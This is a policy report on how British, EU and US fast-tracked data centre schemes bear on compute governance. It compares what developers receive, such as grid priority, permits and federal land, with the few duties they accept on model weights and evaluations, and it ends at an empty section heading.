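# Fast-tracked data centre zones and the governance of frontier compute

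## What are fast-tracked data centre zones, and what is there to govern?

A fast-tracked data centre zone is an area where a government offers builders of large data centres benefits that are hard to get elsewhere in the country, such as quicker planning decisions, earlier grid connections, cheaper power or public land. Britain has named five AI Growth Zones, its term for areas that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts (MW), according to *Data centres*, a briefing for the British Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require every member state to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Governments want these zones mainly for growth and domestic computing capacity. But the zones may also house some of the processing power, or compute, behind the most capable AI models. That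 makes them a matter for compute governance, the attempt to oversee AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

Such zones could help or hinder a government in that task. In the hopeful view, a zone is a chokepoint, a step that developers must pass and that the state can watch or close. A company that needs several hundred megawatts quickly has to describe its plans to the government, and it may accept duties in return for speed. IFP, an American think tank, based its proposal for "Special Compute Zones" on that exchange. The federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and AI and computing firms would commit to protecting their technology from theft by foreign states.

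The pessimistic view is that governments competing for data centres will weaken their rules. If a developer can build in Texas, Northumberland or Riyadh, each government has a reason to demand less than the others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to the countries with the least oversight, though the paper treats the claim with suspicion. Special economic zones (SEZs), areas where business rules, taxes or customs differ from those in the rest of the country, are an older precedent. They have often had laxer rules than their surroundings, according to *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

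Developers do not have to build in a zone, so a zone works as a chokepoint only where the ordinary route is so slow, or so short of power, that they will accept conditions to avoid it.

### Inside a frontier data centre

A data centre looks from above like a warehouse with a lot of cooling equipment. A frontier site, one able to train or run the most capable models, contains tens of thousands of specialised chips that do the calculations. A fast network connects them, because training a large model means splitting one calculation across chips that must keep exchanging results. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the more power they use, the more cooling they need. Vera Rubin, the newest system from the chip designer NVIDIA, links 72 processors in a single rack and cools them entirely with liquid.

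The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, is a well-documented case. Crusoe (2025), the company that built it, designed each of the eight buildings to run up to 50,000 Nvidia chips on one network. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and public filings. Its profile *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's IT power, the power its computing equipment can draw, at 824 MW and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. In the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, servers and networking make up about two thirds of the capital cost of a data centre like this, more than the land and buildings that planning authorities know how to deal with.

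The same data centre can be used for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took up most AI compute, although a single training run needs far more than any single query. Planning permission does not determine which the chips will be used for, and the mix can change after the building opens.

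Several companies usually stand between the land and the model. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, and Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* between them give most of the division of labour in Texas:

| Role | What the company does | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Finds the site, builds the power infrastructure | Lancium |
| Developer | Designs and puts up the buildings | Crusoe |
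| Operator | Runs the facility | Crusoe |
| Cloud provider | Owns the chips and rents them out | Oracle |
| AI developer, the tenant | Trains and runs models | OpenAI |

A planning office or a grid company deals with the upper rows, while rules about AI mostly concern the bottom one. The cloud provider is often the only firm that can directly see both the chips and the customer. A government that wants to use a building permit to influence training therefore needs a chain of contracts to pass the permit's condition on to a company that may not have signed the application.

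Tenants also move. OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts (GW) but then put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft joined Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In Memphis, the AI company SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but its competitor Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites.

The companies in the chain may also answer to different governments. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. The figure is rough, because they counted cloud providers as operators and could not identify an operator for just over half of the projects. But it is large enough to show that a data centre's location does not determine which country's laws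 its operator must obey.

### From megawatts to chips

Governments size their zones in megawatts, but AI rules use a different measure. The EU's AI Act, for instance, singles out models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Relating megawatts to operations starts with the power each chip needs.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips drawing around 30 MW, a figure that IFP uses as its baseline. That is about 1.2 kW per chip, so a 500 MW site, the British threshold, could power about 417,000 such chips.

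Newer chips draw more power. One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power for up to 50,000 chips, or roughly 2.1 kW each. At that rate, 500 MW feeds about 243,000 chips if all of it reaches the computers. If the 500 MW covers the whole site, some of it goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates total power at 147 MW per Abilene building, or 2.9 kW per chip, which lowers the count to about 170,000. The estimate for Vera Rubin is more speculative. Performance charts in NVIDIA's data sheet assume 1,800 watts per processor. If the rest of the equipment adds 74%, the overhead that Epoch AI derives from the previous generation, each chip needs about 3.1 kW, and 500 MW of IT power feeds about 160,000.

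A site with fewer chips can still have more compute, because newer chips are far more powerful. Epoch AI therefore measures sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or some 1,240 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million on 1,400 MW, or nearly 2,600 per megawatt, at Shackelford, a second Stargate campus under construction 20 km away. The same 500 MW threshold for a rule would therefore correspond to around 620,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's hardware and 1.3 million with Shackelford's.

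Megawatts also don't reliably show which sites have the most compute at any one moment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known AI data centre by power, at 1,037 MW, but that Colossus 2 in Memphis has about a third more compute on 946 MW. Power is still a good first filter, because running half a million modern chips requires a large power connection. Britain's data centres have a combined capacity of about 2 GW, so a single 500 MW site would equal a quarter of the national total. However, a legal threshold for frontier compute set in megawatts would need regular revision, because the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

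### What makes compute governable

The case for governing AI through hardware is that compute is easier to monitor and control than the other inputs to a model. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked dataset, and no authority can measure the talent in a research team.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs land, power and cooling that outsiders can find. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and located the site by looking for freshly cleared ground and comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them, as a last resort by unplugging the network cable. It is quantifiable because chips have published specifications,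 so multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second gives the site's capacity.

Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, the concentration of advanced chipmaking in very few firms. This gives leverage to the states where those firms are based, and designating a zone elsewhere does not change that.

These properties are all stronger for the hardware than for the computation. Satellite images can show a cooling tower but not a training run, and Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes cannot establish who uses it. The company holding the chips has the power to exclude, and a planning authority has it only indirectly. Capacity is an upper limit on what a tenant could have computed, not a record of what it did compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and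 found that all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

The argument also depends on how AI develops. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports compute governance but acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to get the same capability from far less compute. Zones for very large campuses are a bet against both changes, at least for as long as the biggest developers keep wanting such campuses.

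### Speed, money or law

Zones differ in what they change for the developer, and some change only the speed of decisions. The EU proposal would cap the permit procedure in an acceleration zone at 12 months. *Special Compute Zones*, a plan from the think tank CFG, would cut that to 180 days and let projects go ahead by default if they met clear environmental and technical standards.

Other zones change the price of building or running a site through taxes or electricity bills. Britain combines the two approaches by promising both faster grid connections and cheaper power in its AI Growth Zones. Governments can also use these measures without creating a zone. *Where to put data centres* (Le Goff, 2025) describes Brazil attracting data centres with a special tax regime and South Korea attracting them with simpler permitting.

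A few zones change the law itself. In December 2025, Saudi Arabia approved regulatory frameworks for four special economic zones, including one for cloud computing and information technology, with effect from April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia approves governance regulations for four special economic zones*. Licensed companies in the cloud zone will be subject only to corporate income tax and not to zakat, an Islamic levy, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia’s cloud SEZ to reshape taxes on digital assets* (2026). A separate Saudi draft law goes much further by providing for "data embassies", which CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* defines as data centres where another country's law applies in place of the host's. Under such an arrangement, the host could know every detail of the building but have given up its authority over what happens on the servers.

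SEZs are the obvious source of experience, since UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 of them by 2018. UNCTAD defines an SEZ as a marked-out area with infrastructure support and a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, most often in customs and tax. Ordinary industrial parks and most science parks don't qualify because they lack a distinct regime, and neither would a data centre zone that offered only faster decisions. Most data centre zones offer speed and sometimes money, whereas SEZs offer money and different laws, so the lessons carry over only where the two overlap. The record of SEZs is a fair guide to how governments compete through tax breaks, but it is much less useful for understanding a government that keeps its rules and applies them faster.

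That last description fits Europe fairly well. *Power and Place*, a survey of seven countries by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds that governments are speeding up procedures for strategically important projects while tightening the substantive duties those projects must meet. This counts against the pessimistic answer, but only on planning and environmental rules, because a country could become stricter about water and noise without imposing any requirements on the AI models.

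### Three tests for a zone

Sorting zones by what they give developers doesn't show what the government gets in return. IFP proposes offering developers speed and money, much as Britain does, but requiring them to take on security duties in exchange. For each zone, the following chapters cover whether the state can see the compute, impose conditions, and enforce them.

To monitor compute, a government would need to know more than that a building exists. It would need to know how many chips of what kind are inside, who rents them and, ideally, whether a very large training run is under way. The air-permit application for the first two Abilene buildings included useful blueprints, but air permits are meant to regulate exhaust from generators and turbines, not to identify AI models.

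To impose conditions, a government needs something the developer badly wants and the legal authority to require a particular duty in exchange. It may lack that authority even when demand is strong. If the law requires that any project meeting a fixed list of environmental and technical standards be allowed to go ahead, as in the CFG plan, officials cannot add a duty to report training runs unless it is already on the list.

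Enforcement comes after the permit, when the campus is running and a company has broken its promise. Someone has to detect the breach, and the penalty has to reach the firm at fault. Cutting off the electricity would punish the operator and every other tenant along with the offender, and a fine may have little effect on a tenant with no assets in the country. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a legal claim over a data centre becomes actual control only with enforcement power, the company's cooperation and the international agreements already in place.

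## What do British and European zones ask of developers?

Developers in Britain's AI Growth Zones, or in the EU's planned acceleration zones, take on duties about electricity, water, land and local jobs, but almost none about AI. No scheme requires a company to report who trains which models on its site, or to secure model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Neither British scheme promises access for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The closest thing to a duty about AI is a voluntary, loosely worded British commitment to share relevant information with the government.

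*Delivering AI Growth Zones* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) describes the British zones and their terms for developers. *The Data Centre Covenant* (HM Treasury, 2026) adds tests for data centres anywhere in the country. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (European Commission, 2026), a draft law of 3 June 2026, contains the EU's terms.

| Scheme | What the developer gets | What the developer has to do | Duties about AI models |
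|---|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zone (Britain) | Priority for grid capacity, up to £24/MWh off electricity, possible ministerial planning decision, single contact point | Show access to 500 MW by 2030 | None |
| Data Centre Covenant, "strategic" sites (Britain) | Reserved or transferred grid connections, planning support, temporary on-site power in rare cases | Meet five tests: energy costs, local investment, environment, jobs, security | None explicit, but a general commitment to share information |
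| Acceleration zone (EU, proposed) | Permits within 12 months, a zone-wide permit prepared in advance, single information point | Meet national sustainability requirements based on EU indicators | None |
| Strategic project (EU, proposed) | Permits within 12 months in a zone or 18 outside, possible public funding | Meet two of five criteria, such as support for public services or the grid | None |

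### The AI Growth Zone offer

The main attraction of an AI Growth Zone is electricity. The British grid has a long queue of projects waiting to connect, including speculative ones that may never go ahead. The government plans to give the zones priority. Officials could reallocate capacity to a zone when a project leaves the queue, and could reserve capacity at a particular connection point for a zone's future use. The government is also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that its whole package will cut the time between a project's start and its site getting electricity by up to five years.

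From April 2027, if the legislation is ready, data centres in the zones will also get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, with a review in 2030. The department estimates that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, saving that much would require using about 3.3 million MWh, which is what the site would use if it ran at 76% of full load all year. The same consumption in the North East would save about £47 million. The department lists no discount for Oxfordshire or Wales, where three of the five zones are.

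Developers get the discount for choosing a useful location. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and a large data centre nearby can use the surplus, which lowers the cost of running the electricity system. The government passes that saving on to the developer and requires nothing further in return.

Ministers can "call in" a planning application and decide it themselves instead of leaving it to the local authority. The government will protect land for later expansion where appropriate, and it is spending £4.5 million on a national team of planning experts to help local authorities. A new Delivery Unit is the single contact point for investors, and each zone gets an account manager and a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, from the zones for 25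 years. The department expects this to bring in around £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site, which gives councils a financial reason to want the data centres built.

The site criteria are mostly physical. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a site must have demonstrable access to 500 MW of power by 2030. The firm points out that this is circular, because many developers can't reach 500 MW in time without the priority access to capacity that zone status brings. The criterion selects for the very large campuses that frontier training needs, although such a campus may end up doing only inference.

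The department's paper states an ambition to make Britain the best place to build and deploy AI "responsibly", but it attaches no duty to the word. That was a choice. Officials assess sites and investors before selecting a zone, decide which projects get reserved capacity, and design the rules for the discount. Developers are not entitled to any of these benefits, so the government could have asked for a security plan or a report on large training runs in exchange.

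### The Data Centre Covenant

John Healey, the Chancellor, announced the Covenant in his Budget on 28 October 2026, amid growing local opposition to data centres. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Five zones at the minimum size of 500 MW would supply only 2.5 GW, so the rest would have to come from larger zones or from sites elsewhere. The Covenant applies both inside and outside the zones. The government encourages every data centre to meet its five tests, and those it considers strategic must meet them to qualify for extra help. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the government as offering faster and more certain delivery "in return for responsible development".

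Most of the tests concern the building and its neighbours. Developers should cover the energy costs they create, so that households don't pay them, and back their requests for grid capacity with credible commitments. Those with strategic sites should agree a Local Benefit Plan, a package of investment in things like transport, parks and town centres that grows with the size of the development. They should create lasting jobs and paid apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers. They may struggle to create many jobs, since data centres need few staff. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, which could house up to ten data centres and is expected to create 400 full-time jobs directly on site.

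Under the Covenant's environmental test, new data centres should have a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, so the whole site uses at most 1.3 times as much energy as its computing equipment. A site drawing 500 MW at that ratio would have about 385 MW for its computers. Strategic data centres should also report their energy use, water use, efficiency and emissions every year. A government could use those reports to estimate how much power the chips used, which is more than it could learn from a planning application.

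The fifth test, on security, comes closest to compute governance. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post on the text, data centres should:

- give public services, such as the National Health Service (NHS), secure and dependable computing power
- cooperate with the country's technical authorities, among them the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)
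- share relevant information with the government
- join official exercises that practise deciding which essential services come first.

Together these commitments look like preparation for a crisis in which compute is scarce and hospitals need it first. HM Treasury's introduction supports that reading. The department argues there that the NHS, defence and other critical services cannot rely entirely on overseas infrastructure, and that domestic capacity would give Britain more options if global supply became constrained. The main concern is access to AI, with much less attention given to the danger that someone might train a hazardous model in Britain or steal one from a British site.

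The commitment to share information could help with overseeing AI. "Relevant" information could include the number and type of chips, the identity of the largest tenants or advance notice of a very large training run. A developer could just as reasonably take it to mean outage reports and an emergency telephone number. Working with the NCSC might make model weights harder to steal, but the test sets no standard for protecting them. Ministers could perhaps count the AI Security Institute among the technical authorities, but cooperating on a building's security is a much smaller commitment than letting the Institute test a tenant's models.

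In return, a strategic site gets the attention of a Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI. The government can reserve grid connections for the site or give it capacity from projects that leave the queue. Officials will work with the grid operator to find places that may have capacity before 2030, and will help strategic projects take over other data centres' connection contracts. The government would allow "exceptionally strategic" projects to generate power on site, for example with gas turbines, until the grid connection is ready.

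The Covenant is voluntary, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty in it for failing a test. A developer who ignores the tests loses the chance of support, which matters to a project stuck in the grid queue but much less once the site has its connection. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, quotes the campaigner Kat Jones, whose group Action to Protect Rural Scotland coordinates opposition to data centres there. Jones's complaint is about climate and energy, but the same weakness would affect the security test.

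The government has also not yet defined "strategic", but has promised to publish a definition and additional criteria for such projects. Until then, it isn't clear whether a data centre in an AI Growth Zone automatically counts as strategic, or whether it could receive the zone's benefits without meeting the tests. Duties about AI would be easiest to add to these unfinished criteria. Because the support is discretionary, ministers could make a strategic site's grid priority depend on reporting its large tenants or meeting a security standard for model weights.

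### British rules that apply everywhere

Other British rules on data centres apply whether or not a site is in a zone. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water and energy. This status mostly gives operators support. The law firm Burness Paull lists extra protection and priority during power failures and cyber attacks, a team of senior officials who watch for threats, and prioritised access to the National Cyber Security Centre.

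Binding duties would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government proposed in November 2025 and kept on its agenda in the King's Speech of May 2026. The bill would bring data centres under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, Britain's existing cybersecurity rules for essential services. Their regulator would be Ofcom, which already oversees telecoms and broadcasting. According to the law firm BCLP, operators would have to report a wider range of cyber incidents to the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours.

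The bill would also give ministers powers over operators. The Secretary of State could direct regulators and the companies they oversee to take specific steps to prevent cyber incidents, according to *Data centres: emerging risks and regulation*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers and impose requirements on them. The government could update the duties through a code of practice without passing a new law. These measures are much firmer than the Covenant's security test, and they would apply to developers outside the zones as well.

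It is still a cybersecurity law, intended to keep a service running. An operator would have to notify Ofcom of incidents that have had, or are likely to have, a significant impact on operations. A power failure that stops a hospital's records system would clearly qualify. The theft of a tenant's model weights might not disrupt operations, and the tenant would probably notice it before the operator did. Incident reports also would not identify the models that a tenant trains when nothing goes wrong.

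The planning benefits have also spread beyond the zones. *Data centres now Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (Harrower and Glasgow, 2026) describes regulations of 8 January 2026 that brought major data centres into the planning regime for large projects such as power stations. Developers can now opt to have the Secretary of State decide their application instead of the local council. According to Osborne Clarke, the first proposed data centre to use this route is a £2 billion project at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire. Local authorities throughout England must also give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. The Covenant offers grid priority to strategic sites in general, so the electricity discount is the clearest benefit that developers can get only in a zone.

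Some of the tougher demands on developers are also national. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the energy regulator Ofgem and the energy department have been working on a commitment fee for data centres that want a grid connection, along with stricter requirements to show that a project is ready. These measures are meant to clear speculative projects out of the queue. The fee would give the government better evidence that a data centre will be built, but no evidence about how it will be used.

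### Acceleration zones in the EU

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act because it thinks Europe has too little computing capacity and depends too heavily on foreign suppliers. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It notes that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. Acceleration zones address the shortage of capacity, and separate parts of the Act deal with dependence.

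Any member state where companies are deploying data centre capacity would have to designate at least one acceleration zone within six months of the law's entry into force. Its government would consider the size of the facilities that could fit, the available grid and network capacity, possible users for waste heat, and the environmental impact. It should prefer brownfield (previously developed) land. The criteria don't include site security or the kind of computing done there, so a country could satisfy the law with a zone for small data centres that never train a large model.

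Under the proposal, the authorities would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone before developers apply. They would then issue an "aggregated baseline permit" covering the authorisations that data centres there normally need. Developers would apply separately only for activities outside that permit, and the authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a comprehensive application. A single information point would help developers with every authorisation, from building permits to the electricity connection.

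This has mixed consequences for compute governance. Officials preparing a baseline permit may not know who will build in the zone, let alone who will train models there, and later there will be fewer separate decisions when they can ask. But a government could write a general duty into the baseline permit, such as requiring any site above a certain capacity to disclose its chips, which would cover every project without a new negotiation.

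The Commission sets few conditions for the zones. If a member state sets sustainability requirements, it must use indicators from the EU's existing energy efficiency rules. Member states must also ensure that developers get access to a zone's resources on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and prevent companies from reserving capacity on speculation or to keep out competitors. The non-discrimination requirement would make it awkward to impose special security duties on one frontier developer. A rule for all sites above a given size would be easier to defend.

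Developers can also seek the status of "data centre strategic project", which the Commission would award to projects that meet at least two of five criteria. These are support for essential public services, highly sustainable or innovative features, a contribution to the electricity grid, use of European chips or computers, and relief of a serious local shortage of compute. The grid criterion refers to security only in the sense of a secure electricity supply. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, strategic projects would get permits within 12 months in an acceleration zone and 18 months elsewhere. Choosing a zone would therefore shorten a strategic project's permit deadline by at most six months, and save whatever paperwork the baseline permit removes.

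Strategic status comes with a sanction that the British Covenant lacks. The Commission could withdraw the status if a project stopped meeting the criteria or had obtained it with incorrect information, and the project would lose every right attached to it. This threat would matter most to a project that still expected public funding, and less to a finished data centre that had already used its fast permit.

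Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission does provide for outside audits of cloud companies, but it ties them to public contracts instead of fast permits. Companies that want to serve public bodies would need recognition at one of four levels of "assurance". For all but the lowest, they would have to pay for an independent audit, give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, and submit the result for review every year. Member states would have to set penalties for violations. The audits are meant to establish whether a foreign government could obtain European data or interrupt the service.

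The draft takes a similar approach to frontier AI. The Commission could recognise "frontier AI priority projects", to which the EU and member states would give computing time. A project would have to be pioneering and involve at least three member states that pool computing resources. The criteria include no duty on model safety or weight security, even though the public would be supplying the compute itself. The Commission would also monitor the total compute available in the EU, but the aim would be to find shortages and places for new zones.

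### What the AI Act already covers

The absence of AI duties from the zones is less serious in the EU because the AI Act already imposes such duties on model developers. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever it trained them. A model sold in Germany falls under the same rules whether it was trained in Texas or in a Polish acceleration zone.

Developers of models above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. European law therefore does require protection of model weights, but the duty falls on the company that develops the model, not the one that builds or runs the data centre. The operator has its own cybersecurity duties under a separate directive, NIS2,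 which also apply whether or not the site is in a zone.

One advantage of this division is that member states cannot offer developers relief from the AI Act's duties as part of a zone's terms, so competition for data centres should not weaken those duties. A developer that wants European customers also can't avoid them by training abroad. The weakness is that the Act is built around the European market, so it has much less force over a model that a company trains in Europe but offers only elsewhere or keeps for its own use. A condition on the data centre could cover such a model, but the Commission has not proposed one.

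In November 2026 the Cloud and AI Development Act was still going through the EU's legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the Parliament's summary of the draft, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The debate has centred on foreign suppliers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Euronews reported that the German software provider Nextcloud thinks the proposal is too timid and wants it extended to the private sector.

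Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes the zones but objects to limiting faster procedures to them. It warns of "two-speed deployment" and fears that a few large companies will crowd out smaller ones. It would prefer support that doesn't depend on location. If legislators agreed, building would become easier across the EU, and developers would have less reason to accept any conditions in a zone.

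Arthur Cox expects adoption no earlier than 2027 or 2028. If the law took effect at the start of 2028, governments would have until mid-2028 to designate zones, and a developer who applied then might wait until mid-2029 for a permit. Parliament and the Council therefore have time to add security duties, but the largest AI campuses of the next two years will get their permits under other rules.

### Building in the British zones so far

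Britain's zones already exist, and the first evidence on their performance is modest. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports an analysis by the property data firm Search Acumen of planning figures obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Culham in Oxfordshire became the first zone in January 2025. The surrounding district, South Oxfordshire, granted one relevant planning permission that year, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023.

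Culham should have been easy to supply with electricity, because the closure of a large fusion experiment there had freed up a substantial grid connection. The figures look better for North Tyneside, which contains part of the North East zone. Permissions there rose from four in 2024 to ten in 2025, but the area was designated only in September 2025, when many of the projects were already in the planning system.

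These counts are weak evidence in either direction. One permission can cover an enormous campus, while many of the recorded projects were minor. Developers may also still be preparing applications, or waiting for a confirmed grid connection before paying the fees. Andrew Lloyd, Search Acumen's managing director, says the data "offers no reassurance" to a company relying on zone status to speed up a consent.

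National figures suggest that permits and electricity aren't the only obstacles. Koopman (2026), in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports a Science Works analysis that found only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction and more than two fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, thinks demand for compute in Britain may be low. Power is still a problem too. Microsoft withdrew from a major AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing electricity threatened the timetable.

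The lack of tenants also affects what a government could ask for. If a developer has no customer when it applies for grid priority, it can't tell officials who will train models on the site, and any duty about training would have to bind a company that arrives later. In the South Wales zone, the first announced commercial customer is Nebius, which has agreed to install AI infrastructure at Vantage Data Centers' Newport campus. Nebius rents computing power to other companies, so the announcement doesn't show whose models will run there.

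## What became of the United States' conditions for data centres on federal land?

For six months in 2025, the United States planned to impose AI duties that British and European zones lack. President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for frontier data centres, on condition that the companies protected model weights and helped the government evaluate models. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and offered federal land without those conditions.

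The two orders allow something close to a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is seriously limited because Trump revoked Biden's terms before the Energy Department had asked for bids, so nobody knows which companies would have accepted them.

### Biden's lease terms

Biden signed his order on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), published in the Federal Register, required each department to look for at least three sites suitable for "frontier" data centres. It defined these as data centres able to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, in performance or in the compute used to make it. That definition would have kept pace with better chips, though officials would have had to judge what each proposed cluster could do.

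A company bidding for a site would have had to describe the frontier training it planned there and its proposed security measures. The winners would then have signed leases or contracts with these main duties:

| Duty | Who had to accept it |
|---|---|
| Meet cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that cover model weights | No party named; applies to the site and the work done there |
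| Sign a memorandum on model evaluations with the Commerce Department | Owners or operators of frontier data centres |
| Help assess what the models mean for national security, and offer them for government use | Owners or operators of AI data centres |
| Report investors, and limit the role of any the government objects to | Companies contracting with the department |
| Secure enough new clean power | Companies building, owning or operating the site |
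| Pay all costs, including market rent and eventual decommissioning | Companies contracting with the department |
| Plan to offer spare compute to start-ups and small firms | Owners or operators of frontier data centres |
| Buy some American-made advanced chips, or plan to | AI developers that own and operate the data centre |

The departments had to include these terms only as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed, so they had some room to leave out a duty.

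The security condition was the broadest, covering the site's buildings and equipment and any model weights that anyone developed, used or stored there. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through its standards agency and that agency's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The Defense Department had a year to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department would then impose essentially the same rules on its sites, as far as the law allowed.

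The evaluation term was weaker. Companies had to sign a memorandum "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models, so that the institute could assess national security and other significant risks. The order did not require a model to pass any test or give the institute power to delay a release, but it would have given government evaluators agreed access to the models on these sites.

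Biden required much more on electricity than Britain or the EU does. A lessee needed new clean generation that could deliver power to the data centre and matched its consumption hour by hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

Labour standards were less secure because the order's list of lease terms did not include any. Bidders could improve their chances by promising to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices or sign an agreement with unions before construction, and a department could perhaps have written a winner's promises into its lease.

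### Builders, operators and AI developers

Biden's order assigned most duties to whoever built, owned or operated the data centre. It defined "non-Federal parties" as private companies that contracted with one of the two departments. An AI developer that only rented capacity from such a company would not have counted as a non-Federal party. The order explicitly let different companies own the infrastructure, operate it and carry out the work inside.

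That would have suited a company that trained models in its own data centre. In a chain like the one at Abilene, the operator would have had to sign the evaluation memorandum despite having no models to evaluate. It could have promised access only if its contract with the tenant provided for it. The only lease term that explicitly mentions AI developers concerns where their chips are made, and it applies only to developers that also own and operate the site.

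The memorandum was to cover any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the federal site. A model trained in a private data centre in Texas would have been covered if the company later ran it at the site. A single federal site could therefore have brought a developer's best model under the memorandum, unless the developer used the site only for less important models.

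### What Trump's order changed

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked Biden's in a single sentence. It did not amend the lease terms or replace them with lighter ones. Instead, it created a category of "Qualifying Projects" that can get federal help. A project needs to meet only one of these criteria:

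- at least $500 million in committed capital spending
- more than 100 MW of additional electrical load
- protection of national security
- designation by the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy.

The $500 million spending threshold hardly matters for data centres. The order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW for AI, so every such project qualifies by its load. The threshold matters more for the other infrastructure the order covers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories.

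The 100 MW threshold is also low for frontier compute. It would power about 34,000 chips at the rate Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, enough for two thirds of one of the eight buildings there. The British threshold for an AI Growth Zone is five times higher. Trump's category therefore includes many data centres that could not train a leading model, which would make it a poor basis for duties about frontier training.

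Qualifying projects may get loans, grants or tax incentives, and agencies must look for ways to shorten the projects' environmental reviews. The Interior and Energy Departments can authorise data centres on federal sites they identify. The Defense Department can lease land on military bases through a competition.

Trump's order kept none of the duties on model weights, evaluations, clean power or labour that Biden's order had imposed. Its remaining security language is general. Defense Department leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations", which seems to mean protecting the base and its personnel more than a tenant's models. Developers can still offer models for voluntary testing under a 2026 executive order. The departments could also still write security duties into their own solicitations and leases, because Trump's order does not forbid it.

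Trump's order also weakened the government's bargaining position with developers. Biden's order had a section on speeding up permits for data centres on federal sites. Trump's has the Environmental Protection Agency help speed up permits on both federal and non-federal land, and its financial support doesn't depend on who owns the land. Developers on private land can now get much of the same help, so a federal lease is worth less to them and the government can ask for less in return.

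### From four sites to three projects

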